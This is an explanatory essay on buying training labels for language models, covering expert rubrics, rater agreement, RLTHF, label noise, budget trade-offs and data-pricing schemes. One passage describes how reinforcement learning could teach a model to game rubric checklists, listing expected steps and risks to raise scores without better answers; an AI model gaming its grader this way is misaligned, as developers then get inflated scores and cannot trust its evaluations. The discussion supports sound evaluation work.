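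Although the test matches the answers well, it doesn't closely reflect how developers usually buy judgements. Raters had studied and scored both answers before comparing them, which may have made the comparisons more careful. Scoring the answers in pairs may also have made the ratings more consistent. A developer who buys only ratings, one answer at a time, may not get results this good.

RewardBench has also become less useful. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that its correct maths answers put the result in a box while the wrong ones use a different layout, so a reward model could pick the correct answer by layout alone. For some other items, GPT-4 decided which answer was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. By 2025, the top models scored above 95% and had little room to improve.

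Ratings have a practical advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. A reward model trained on them predicts scores on the raters' own scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can keep every answer that scores above 3.5. NVIDIA's best comparison model gave the RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, which were meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend rating models for filtering training data and comparison models for reinforcement learning.

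### Specialist raters in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, contains 40,476 comparisons between responses, each with a preference strength and a short explanation. That is more than four times as many as its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. The comparisons came from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. After similar filtering, agreement between raters ranged from 0.857 for the other languages to 0.897 for programming. This was about the same as the 0.878 in HelpSteer2-Preference, although the conversations were usually longer.

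Asking raters how much better one response is than another brings back a problem with ratings, which is that people may use the same scale differently. Scale's raters most often said "better", while the multilingual raters supplied by Translated gave judgements clustered around no difference. The researchers suspect that the companies trained people differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. If training is the reason, "slightly better" from one supplier may mean the same as "better" from another, and a reward model that uses strength as a weight will learn more from the supplier whose raters use stronger words.

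NVIDIA tested its reward models on two harder benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Training on all of the larger dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, gave scores of 78.5% and 68.9%, slightly above the 77.3% and 68.6% from training the same starting model on HelpSteer2-Preference. Training on only some of the HelpSteer3-Preference data gave the best results. The multilingual part alone gave 82.4% on RM-Bench, and the three English parts together gave 73.7% on JudgeBench.

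The model trained only on programmers' comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give 50%. NVIDIA had asked the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark counted only correctness. A developer that wanted a strict checker of code could have hired the same programmers, but would have needed to ask them to judge correctness alone.

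### Turning a judgement into a checklist

A helpfulness score of 3 doesn't show why the rater chose it. A lawyer may have taken off a point for a missing deadline or for an unclear explanation. *Xpertbench* (2026) criticises broad scales for missing the technical requirements of professional work. Partly in response, it offers a set of professional tasks with 15 to 40 checks each. With a rubric, the expert writes the requirements down before anyone grades an answer.

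Scale AI had lawyers and finance professionals write the grading criteria for *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional reasoning. Each criterion had to check one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information a grader would need. Criteria couldn't overlap, and together they were supposed to cover everything in a perfect answer. For each criterion, the expert chose one of six levels of importance, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level. Weights ran from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults.

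*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of choosing a restaurant in New York City for a Tuesday dinner with a vegan friend. An expert might turn this request into the rubric below, shown with grades for two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests a restaurant that is open on Tuesday night | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a restaurant with vegan main courses | +10 | Yes | Yes |
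| Suggests a restaurant in New York City | +10 | Yes | No |
| Gives the price range | +3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to book | +2 | No | Yes |
| Describes a dish the restaurant doesn't serve | −8 | Yes | No |

PRBench's formula adds the weights of all the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive weights:

score = sum of weights met / sum of positive weights

Answer A scores (10 + 10 + 10 − 8) / 35 = 0.63, and answer B scores (10 + 10 + 3 + 2) / 35 = 0.71. B scores higher even though its restaurant is in Boston, which makes the answer useless. PRBench reserves its highest level for criteria that an adequate answer must meet, but the formula still lets small merits make up for failing one. A developer could give zero to any answer that fails one of these criteria, but then a single grading mistake would also give zero to a good answer.

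### How well experts and graders agree

PRBench has 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals. A second expert reviewed each rubric and suggested changes. At the end, independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria to be accurate, relevant and well constructed, which leaves about one disputed criterion per question. (Scale sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that experts can produce it reliably.)

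To measure agreement on grading, two experts checked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions. Three language models graded the same answers.

| Who graded | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Two experts | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 and an expert | 0.605 |
| o4-mini and an expert | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and an expert | 0.535 |

If the answers met about half of the criteria, a kappa of 0.589 means the experts disagreed on about one criterion in five. That seems like a lot for yes-or-no questions designed to be objective. Agreement was still higher than for overall verdicts on WebGPT, where kappa was just under 0.5, although the tasks were very different. Some disagreements also cancel out in the total score, because one expert may be stricter than another on one criterion and more lenient on the next.

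Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so Akyürek and colleagues used the cheaper one, o4-mini, to grade everything. An expert only has to write the rubric once for the automatic grader to apply it to any number of answers, whereas a person who scores answers from 0 to 4 has to read every new one.

Agreement figures for automatic graders can also be misleading. In *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use software tools for financial tasks, people rated final answers from 1 to 5. Their agreement with one another, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.567, while the automatic grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.720. This doesn't show that the grader was better than a person, because a consensus contains less individual error than one person's ratings, and even an ordinary rater would usually agree with it more than with another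 individual. PRBench's comparison is fairer because it measured the models against individual experts.

Experts agreed far more on ProfBench than on PRBench. NVIDIA built ProfBench from 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and 38 experts wrote the tasks and their criteria. When two more specialists rechecked 1,127 judgements, agreement reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Experts had spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and reviewers had marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. This extra work may explain the higher agreement. Another possible reason is that many ProfBench criteria only require checking whether a report states a particular fact, which is easier to judge.

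*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, points out that inconsistent experts also make it harder to test an automatic grader. If two experts would grade an answer differently, the grader's disagreement with one of them doesn't show that the grader is wrong. *Thomson* recommends closing gaps in the instructions before asking experts to grade anything, since their time is expensive.

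An automatic grader may also favour answers from its own model family. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared how generously each grader and the experts marked answers from three models. Longer reasoning generally brought a grader's judgments closer to the experts' but also increased its bias between models. A developer comparing its own model with a competitor's should therefore use a grader from neither company, or check the grader's bias first.

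### What the list leaves out

PRBench's reviewers judged whether each listed criterion belonged, so the 93.9% figure is not evidence that the lists were complete. An expert may leave out a requirement because it seems too obvious to mention, such as not burying an urgent warning on the fourth page.

Some qualities are hard to write as yes-or-no checks. Only 3.0% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, while the others concern facts and reasoning. A report could meet nearly all the criteria and still be tedious or give trivial points as much space as important ones. A rater comparing two whole reports would probably notice either problem, even if they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

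Language models can also write rubrics, but theirs leave out more than experts' do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a benchmark on which graders were about 27% more accurate with experts' criteria than with model-written ones. The model-written criteria focused on surface features such as length and format, and omitted unstated constraints and whether the task was feasible.

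A list can also penalise a good answer that the expert didn't think of. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a market shock without being forced to sell. A criterion worth 10 points requires the answer to name four particular steps, including asset sales. An answer that names three and proposes a better fourth gets none of the 10 points. Another criterion gives 10 points for at least three numerical warning signs. The rubric lists sensible examples, but a model could also earn the points with three poorly chosen warning signs.

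This matters more when developers use rubrics for training, which researchers have begun to explore. If a model has never trained on a rubric, meeting its criteria is a reasonable sign that it understands the subject. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, so a model could learn to mention many steps, risks and thresholds because rubrics often ask for them. ProfBench's grader would have trouble detecting this, because it is given the answer and one criterion at a time but not the original task. An answer that met every criterion but misunderstood the request could get full marks.

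Writing longer answers, the obvious way to raise rubric scores without improving quality, didn't work especially well on PRBench. Three models wrote answers nearly twice as long as those of the best-scoring models and still scored lower. This is mildly reassuring, but the test used finished models and doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained against these rubrics. A developer training on them could hold some rubrics out and occasionally have experts compare whole answers from the old and new models. If rubric scores kept rising but experts stopped preferring the new answers, the model would probably be learning to satisfy the rubrics without giving better answers.

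## Experiments on whether better labels train better models

Better raters are worth a higher price only if their labels train a better model. How much they improve it depends on how accurate the combined labels of several cheaper raters would be, and on whether those raters all make the same mistakes.

### How many ordinary raters one good rater replaces

Three raters who are each right 70% of the time, like those in the 2022 voting example, reach about 78% by majority vote if their mistakes are independent. For raters who are right with probability p, the calculation adds the chance that all three are right to the chance that exactly two are:

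P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When raters who are each right 70% of the time vote, the majority is right 84% of the time with five raters and 87% with seven. A developer that relied on five-rater votes could instead pay one rater who is right 85% of the time five times as much per judgement, and would get slightly more accurate labels for the same money.

This equivalence fails when raters make the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of persuasive wrong answers. A small trial of voting would reveal little about these shared mistakes. Suppose every rater gets the same 15% of pairs wrong and is right about 82% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%.

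| Raters voting | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 15% of pairs fool everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 81% |
| 7 | 87% | 83% |
| Very many | close to 100% | 85% at most |

A developer that tried voting with three raters would see the same improvement in both cases, so it couldn't tell which case it was in. If three specialists were each right 85% of the time on every kind of pair and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time, well above the 85% maximum for the cheaper raters.

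A developer can also spread its extra judgements over new pairs instead of repeating old ones. If mistakes are random, the number of labels needed to train a model to a given standard grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the share of labels that are correct. The value of (2p − 1)² is 0.16 for a 70% rater and 0.49 for an 85% rater, so one label from the 85% rater is worth about three from 70% raters on different pairs. At that ratio, the researcher who offered three times the current price in 2022 would have paid a fair price. A majority vote of three 70% raters on the same pair has a value of 0.32, so those three labels are worth about as much as two on different pairs.

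That is a reason to label every item once before labelling any item twice. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes this strategy for image classifiers, and OpenAI mostly bought one judgement per pair of summaries. Repeated labels are more useful in test sets, because a wrong reference answer misleads everyone who uses the test. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, three experts judged each item and the majority decided. The researchers also raised agreement by telling the experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions, which adds no cost per label.

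### RLTHF and the choice of what people label

If a cheap label is usually right, a developer can save money by having people judge only the items where it is probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report that this matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picks the better answer in every pair.
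2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and then use it to score the same pairs. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the answer it chose.
3. They sort the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A difference near zero or below it makes the label suspect.
4. They flip the most suspect labels automatically, and people judge the next most suspect pairs.
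5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the AI labels that look safe. They leave out many of the doubtful ones, and then sort the pairs again.

They ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, with new human labels for 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

The two datasets were Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless replies and OpenAI's 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Human labels covered roughly 9,700 of the reply pairs and 6,500 of the summary pairs. On held-out pairs, the reward model's accuracy was 89.6% for the replies, up from GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% for the summaries, up from 78.8%.

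Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to judge how often each trained version beat the original model.

| Labels used | Win rate, replies | Win rate, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
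| AI labels, plus human labels on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 0.8 points. These figures seem to support the claim that RLTHF matches full human labelling, but the claim that it does better is less certain. The summaries were also an easy case, since AI labels alone came within a point of human labels on every pair.

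The "human effort" is where I'd expect most readers to be misled, because nobody judged anything for the experiment. 

The researchers took the human labels from public datasets but altered them first. They trained a reward model on all the original human judgements and flipped the labels it contradicted, which were 25% of those for replies and 20% of those for summaries. Every condition used the altered datasets as its source of human labels. The 6% therefore contains information from all 161,000 original judgements, which a developer starting with unlabelled pairs wouldn't have. The altered labels are probably also easier for a reward model to learn than real judgements, since a reward model helped produce them.

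Training on the original human labels gave win rates of 51.0% and 59.4%, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% after flipping. For the replies, cleaning up the labels this way added almost five points without any new human work.

RLTHF measures the effect of choosing which items humans label, along with the way the researchers trained on them. It doesn't compare experts with crowdworkers. The random and the selected labels came from the same source, so a vendor that cites the result as a reason to hire experts is misusing it. The researchers report that accuracy rose 15.9 times as much per human label as with random selection on the replies, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries, but the random condition just mixed human labels in with GPT-4o's. In a separate test on the replies, which started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, choosing the right pairs helped very little until the researchers also repeated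 the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels, which kept the AI labels from outweighing the human ones. Five rounds of the full method reached 87.7%, compared with 75.8% without those two steps and 75.7% with no human labels at all.

Real raters would also find the selected pairs unusually hard. OpenAI's weakest raters agreed with researchers only about 65% of the time on the hardest summaries. Better raters may therefore be worth the most on selected pairs, but RLTHF didn't vary who judged them.

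### How much harm wrong labels do

Several experiments vary the share of wrong labels directly. Many of them train models on problems with checkable answers, where a program rewards the model if its final answer matches a reference answer. In these experiments, a wrong reference answer stands in for a wrong human judgement.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a claim that models learn maths almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. After they removed those, a model trained only on wrong answers was 8% to 10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. When half the answers were wrong, none of the five improved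 training algorithms they tried recovered the lost accuracy.

Their test on human errors is more useful to a buyer. They took 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions and the database queries people wrote to answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and 372 items (62%) needed changes. Five models trained on the uncorrected items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Only the quality of the human work differed, so the comparison comes close to directly measuring what careful labelling adds. However, the original error rate was very high, and a developer whose raters are wrong a fifth of the time can expect a smaller gain.

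In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found much less harm from wrong answers. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistakes. With up to 30% of answers wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once 50% were wrong.

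Qwen's earlier training probably explains its tolerance of wrong labels. A small Qwen model with extra maths training gained about 30 points on a standard maths test after practising on only eight problems, and using 2,048 problems added little. A set of 2,048 problems with 70% wrong answers still contains more than 600 correct ones, far more than eight. The labels mostly bring out an ability the model already has. Rahman and colleagues even got a Llama model to learn from data with 70% wrong answers by first training it on more mathematical text and worked solutions, so preparing the model can sometimes substitute for cleaning the labels.

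The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model can keep most of its gains over its starting point and still perform worse than it would have with clean data. Buyers pay for better labels to close that gap.

The kind of mistake matters too. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that match an answer the model sometimes produces from those that match an answer it never produces. If the model never produces the wrong answer, it is never rewarded for it, and the item is merely wasted. If it sometimes does, training makes the mistake more common. If this is right, the most harmful labels come from labellers who make the same mistakes as the model, such as a rater copying from a similar chatbot. This doesn't fit well with Zhu and Kang's finding that accuracy fell below that of the untrained model when the reference answers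 were random numbers, which a model should rarely produce.

In some experiments on preference data, noise also did little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench with clean labels and 0.804 after the researchers randomised 25% of them. The loss was small, but perhaps only an eighth of the labels were wrong, since a random label is still correct about half the time. When the researchers shifted the labels systematically, the score was between 0.808 and 0.846.

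A reward model's accuracy can understate the damage from noisy labels, because training then pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. In simulations for *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a language model trained with a clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for one trained with a noisy reward model. The second model's answers also got worse late in training. In one case in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), added noise slightly improved a model's accuracy at picking the better answer, but the answers it wrote won less often. OpenAI used reward-model accuracy when it found that dropping low-agreement raters didn't help, so that finding doesn't show whether the final summaries would have improved.

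Changing labels at random also assumes an easier kind of noise than real datasets contain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, whereas Xu and colleagues flipped 25%. Neither figure is a count of mistakes. Trained raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* regularly couldn't tell with confidence which of two answers was better, and more expensive raters may have the same difficulty.

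### Cheap and expensive labels on the same budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a budget between accurate labels and cheap ones. They trained Llama 3 8B on language tasks with two possible answers. They set a notional cost of $1 for each accurate label and $0.10 for each cheap one, which came from a much smaller model.

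| Budget | Best mixture found | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | Cheap labels only | 70% |
| $257 | About 90% cheap labels | 77% |
| $1,025 | About 30% cheap labels | 82% |
| $4,097 | Accurate labels only | 87% |

A developer with $257 does best by spending roughly half of it on cheap labels and half on accurate ones. Once the model has learned most of what it can from the cheap labels, another dollar improves it more if spent on accurate ones. With more money, the developer can afford enough accurate labels to skip the cheap ones.

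Choosing which items to label accurately helped much less in Mallen and Belrose's experiments than in RLTHF. When they bought accurate labels for the items the model was least certain about, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% on a budget of $257, which is within the margin of error, and didn't rise on a budget of $1,025. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points on the same budget.

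Larger models needed fewer labels. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, 256 to 1,024 accurate labels were enough to get most of the available accuracy from Llama 3 70B, but not reliably from the 8B version. If that pattern holds, label quality matters more relative to quantity for stronger models, since a developer can afford accurate labels for the few items it needs. The researchers call their evidence for this weak.

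In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference data with conversations that one model wrote and another judged. They estimated that a human preference pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs a cent or two. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. At $13,000, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. OpenAI's summary comparisons never matched the synthetic data.

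Most of that advantage comes from price. For helpfulness, about 9,800 synthetic pairs cost $100, while 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000. With roughly equal numbers of pairs, the human data was better for those two models but cost 130 times as much.

The experiment also compares whole datasets, not different labels on the same pairs. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers. Many of the summaries in OpenAI's data came from its 2020 models, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones, so the synthetic data may have won because its answers were better, regardless of who labelled them. An AI judge also decided the win rates, and it may share some preferences with the AI that labelled the synthetic data.

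Training on human feedback sometimes made models worse. In one dataset, preferences were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three models trained on it ended up worse than before training. Small amounts of data could also do harm. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and recovering took about 6,000 comparisons.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. For Llama on summaries, spending 99% of $13,000 on human data and 1% on synthetic data buys about 9,900 human and 6,700 synthetic pairs. All the mixtures Banerjee and colleagues tried in this setting had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic data. RLTHF also combined human and AI labels and got much better results, but its human labels corrected the AI's mistakes on the same set of pairs, which pooling two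 unrelated datasets doesn't do.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) offer a method for splitting a budget between correct labels and human preferences over AI-generated labels. The method minimises the error of a statistical estimate, so its results don't show which split would train the best chatbot.

### Experts and trained raters

The direct way to measure the effect of expertise is to have experts and crowdworkers judge the same pairs and train a model on each group's labels. The MultiPref dataset would allow this, because each of its pairs has two judgements from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, but it drew one of the four judgements at random for each pair to imitate normal data collection, so its results reflect a mixture of the two groups' labels.

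*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested the effect of training raters rather than the effect of their credentials. The researchers taught one group to compare short stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards collected along the way, and another to judge how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones. Judgements from the second group produced near-optimal behaviour more often than judgements from an untaught group, while teaching the first rule led to comparatively poor performance. Training raters can therefore improve a model, but the developer has to teach them the right standard, and checking how well they follow the instructions won't show whether the standard is right.

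### When to pay for quality, quantity or selection

Better labels help most when cheap raters make the same mistakes as one another, when the label errors are ones the model already tends to make, or when much of the data is wrong, as in BIRD. Buying accurate labels also becomes the better choice once a developer can afford enough of them to train on them alone, which took about a thousand in Mallen and Belrose's experiments.

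Buying more labels works better than buying more accurate ones when mistakes are scattered and the budget covers at most a few dozen accurate labels. Selecting which labels to correct works best when the cheap labels are mostly right and the errors conflict with the rest of the data. The developer then has to give the corrected labels enough weight in training, and needs raters who can handle the difficult pairs selected for correction.

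None of these experiments compared a model trained on crowdworkers' judgements with one trained on experts' judgements of the same items, with both groups paid market rates. In the closest, the BIRD corrections, researchers fixed database queries that have checkable answers. Developers pay experts mainly for work that a program can't check, such as legal or medical advice, where the gain from a better rater could be much larger than 12% or close to zero.

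## Four proposals for setting the price of training data

A developer that can't measure how much experts' judgements improve a model can't base their price on the improvement. Researchers and companies have proposed four other ways to set a price. A buyer can hold an auction, look up what it would cost to have an AI model do the same work, add up the wages needed to recreate the data, or spend in proportion to the computing power used for training.

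These rules can produce very different prices. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons that take a rater ten minutes each, as on WebGPT, and will spend $200,000 on computing power for the training run that uses them. Three suppliers offer to do the work for $4, $5 and $7 a comparison.

| Rule | Price per comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Auction that pays the winner the second-lowest offer | $5 |
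| Price of an AI label, if it would serve equally well | about 1 cent |
| Cost of making the data again, at $20 an hour | $3.33 |
| Same spending on data as on computing power | $20 |

### An auction among suppliers

In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A buyer of data can run the auction in reverse, so that the supplier with the lowest offer gets the contract and is paid the amount of the second-lowest offer.

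Suppose the three offers above are the lowest prices at which each supplier would take the work. The first supplier wins and receives $5. It would have received the same $5 if it had offered $4.50, because the second supplier's offer sets the price. If it had offered $5.50, it would have lost the contract and missed $1 of profit per comparison. If the second supplier had offered $3.50, it would have won but received only $4 for work that it needs $5 to do. Each supplier therefore does best by offering its true minimum, whatever the others do. If the winner received its own offer instead, each supplier would have a reason to ask for more than its minimum.

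This works well when the suppliers sell the same thing. But a company whose raters click at random can undercut everyone, so the buyer has to check quality before it compares prices.

In *VickreyFeedback*, Zhang and Duan (2024) designed an auction for RLHF data that tries to account for quality. The suppliers are language models, which sell answers rather than judgements. Four models answer the same instruction and declare how good their answers are. The buyer trains on the two best answers as a pair, with the best as preferred and the second best as rejected, and pays both suppliers according to the declared quality of the second-best answer. Zhang and Duan assume that quality is proportional to length, so if the answers are 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), the buyer pays each of the top two suppliers for 300 tokens.

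Their payment rule doesn't encourage honesty as Vickrey's does. In a Vickrey auction, a bidder who exaggerates risks paying more than the item is worth to them. Here the suppliers receive the money, so a supplier that exaggerates its quality can only gain. The supplier of the 300-token answer even sets its own price, and could earn more by declaring 390 tokens. If the buyer counts the tokens itself, the supplier can instead pad the answer, producing the verbosity that Schulman complained about. Padding is profitable whenever extra tokens cost less to write than the buyer pays for them.

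The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because Zhang and Duan assumed that suppliers were honest. They took about 64,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each instruction, and used GPT-4's scores as the declared qualities. They built the auction data by pairing each instruction's highest-scoring answer with the second highest, and the ordinary data by pairing it with one of the other three at random. They then trained a small language model on each dataset and had GPT-4o judge the results.

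With a quarter of the data, the model trained on auction pairs was better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. As the amount of data grew, the model trained on ordinary pairs became the better one, probably because the auction pairs contained few bad answers for a model to learn to avoid. Zhang and Duan closed this gap by giving more weight to auction pairs whose two answers had scores further apart. On the full dataset, the model trained this way won about half of its comparisons with the model trained on ordinary pairs.

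Each auction pair used more tokens, since better answers tended to be longer. The auction pairs still trained the best model on a budget of about 15 million tokens, but ordinary pairs had a better chance of doing so on larger budgets. Zhang and Duan measured cost by counting the tokens in the answers used, not the auction's payments. The experiment therefore compares two ways to choose the rejected answer, and gives a developer little reason to think that an auction would lower the price of human judgements.

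### The price of an AI substitute

A buyer who can get an equally useful label from an AI model has no reason to pay a person more for it. If one human label is as useful as ten AI labels, the buyer should pay at most ten times the AI price for it.

AI-generated data was already cheap before ChatGPT became widely used. In *Unnatural Instructions* (December 2022), Honovich, Scialom and colleagues estimated that an OpenAI model could generate a training example, in this case an instruction with an answer rather than a preference, for $0.02, compared with at least $0.50 for a person to write one. Only 113 of the 200 generated examples they checked were correct, which raises the price of a correct one to about $0.035. With 64,000 examples of each kind, the model trained on human-written data did better on one of the four benchmarks, which was built from the same collection as that data. Even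 on that benchmark, the generated data gave better results for the same money.

More recent comparisons give larger gaps.

| Work | Human price | AI price | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an instruction and answer, 2022 | at least $0.50 | $0.02 | at least 25 |
| Preference pair for helpfulness, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.0102 | about 127 |
| Preference pair for summaries, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.0194 | about 67 |
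| Labelling a comment as hostile or not, 2026 | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 77 |

The preference prices come from Banerjee and colleagues. They calculated the $1.30 figure by dividing the $60,000 or more that Anthropic had spent on crowdworkers for a 2022 project by the number of conversations collected, rather than using a current quotation. Their conclusions stayed the same for any price from $1.00 to $1.60.

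Of the $1,068 AI price for helpfulness, $1,053 went on judging the answers rather than writing them. The researchers had the AI judge vote 32 times on each pair, so each vote cost about 0.03 cents. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed, so most pairs needed far fewer votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when AI judges make related errors, even a large panel may be worth only a few independent votes. By the standard formula, 32 votes whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3 are worth 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.3), or about three independent votes.

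The cheaper labels in the last row come from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026). Six people labelled 5,000 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, which cost $416 at £9 an hour plus Prolific's fee. The comments were short, and the raters made about one judgement every 12 seconds, counting every rater's label when several people labelled the same comment. This speed explains most of the difference between 8 cents and $1.30, so a price per label means little unless the buyer knows how long the label takes.

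Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, label about 26,000 comments for $28. Small models trained on those labels detected hostility better than ones trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. But the GPT-5.2 labels had this advantage only when the researchers split the task into two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. The $28 doesn't include the work of developing these questions, which the researchers had written for their human raters after the raters agreed poorly in an early trial with a single question.

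The researchers also needed 1,200 comments, each with several human labels, to test the trained models. Without these, they could not have known that the AI labels were good enough. AI labels may therefore replace human labels in the training data but not in the test data.

AI ratings can still make estimates from human test labels more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI model rate every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item where the AI predicts human ratings poorly. As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between AI and human scores. At that level, adding AI scores makes a human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. A developer with 1,000 human labels would gain the equivalent of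 500 more, which would cost $650 at $1.30 each. By the usual formula, even unlimited AI scores of that quality would raise the multiple only to about 1.7, so the developer would still need human labels.

The main weakness of this rule is that it applies only when an AI label serves as well as a human one. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI labels as biased wherever the AI's chance of preferring an answer differs from people's. Suppose 60% of people prefer the blunter of two answers, but an AI judge picks the gentler one 80% of the time. A million AI labels would measure the judge's preference very precisely and still give the wrong winner. The price of an AI label then sets no limit on what a human label is worth. The developer can't tell whether AI labels serve equally well without first buying some human labels.

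### The cost of making the data again

Another approach is to price data by the work that went into it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the text that language models train on. Their estimate covers only the text used for initial training, not human feedback. Developers copy most of that text from the internet without paying.

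Their method needs only the number of words in a dataset. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel. They chose low figures deliberately, so that nobody could dismiss the result as inflated. (At 30 words a minute, they note, their paper would have taken about two hours to write.)

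Kandpal and Raffel applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with estimates of each model's training cost, which covered hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries. The text would usually have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was cheap to train. Many recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion. Three of the ten companies examined would have owed more for one model's training text than they earned in a year.

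Good text would cost far more to produce than this method estimates. The method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but producing its 15th edition cost about $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much. Because the method counts only words, it gives spam the same price as encyclopaedia text of the same length.

Applying the same approach to human feedback means multiplying raters' time by a wage, so the result depends heavily on the wage chosen. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay for labelling work of roughly $1 to $50 an hour, which would put the price of a ten-minute comparison between 17 cents and $8.33. The price would also double if the rater took twice as long, whether because they were being careful or because they were bored.

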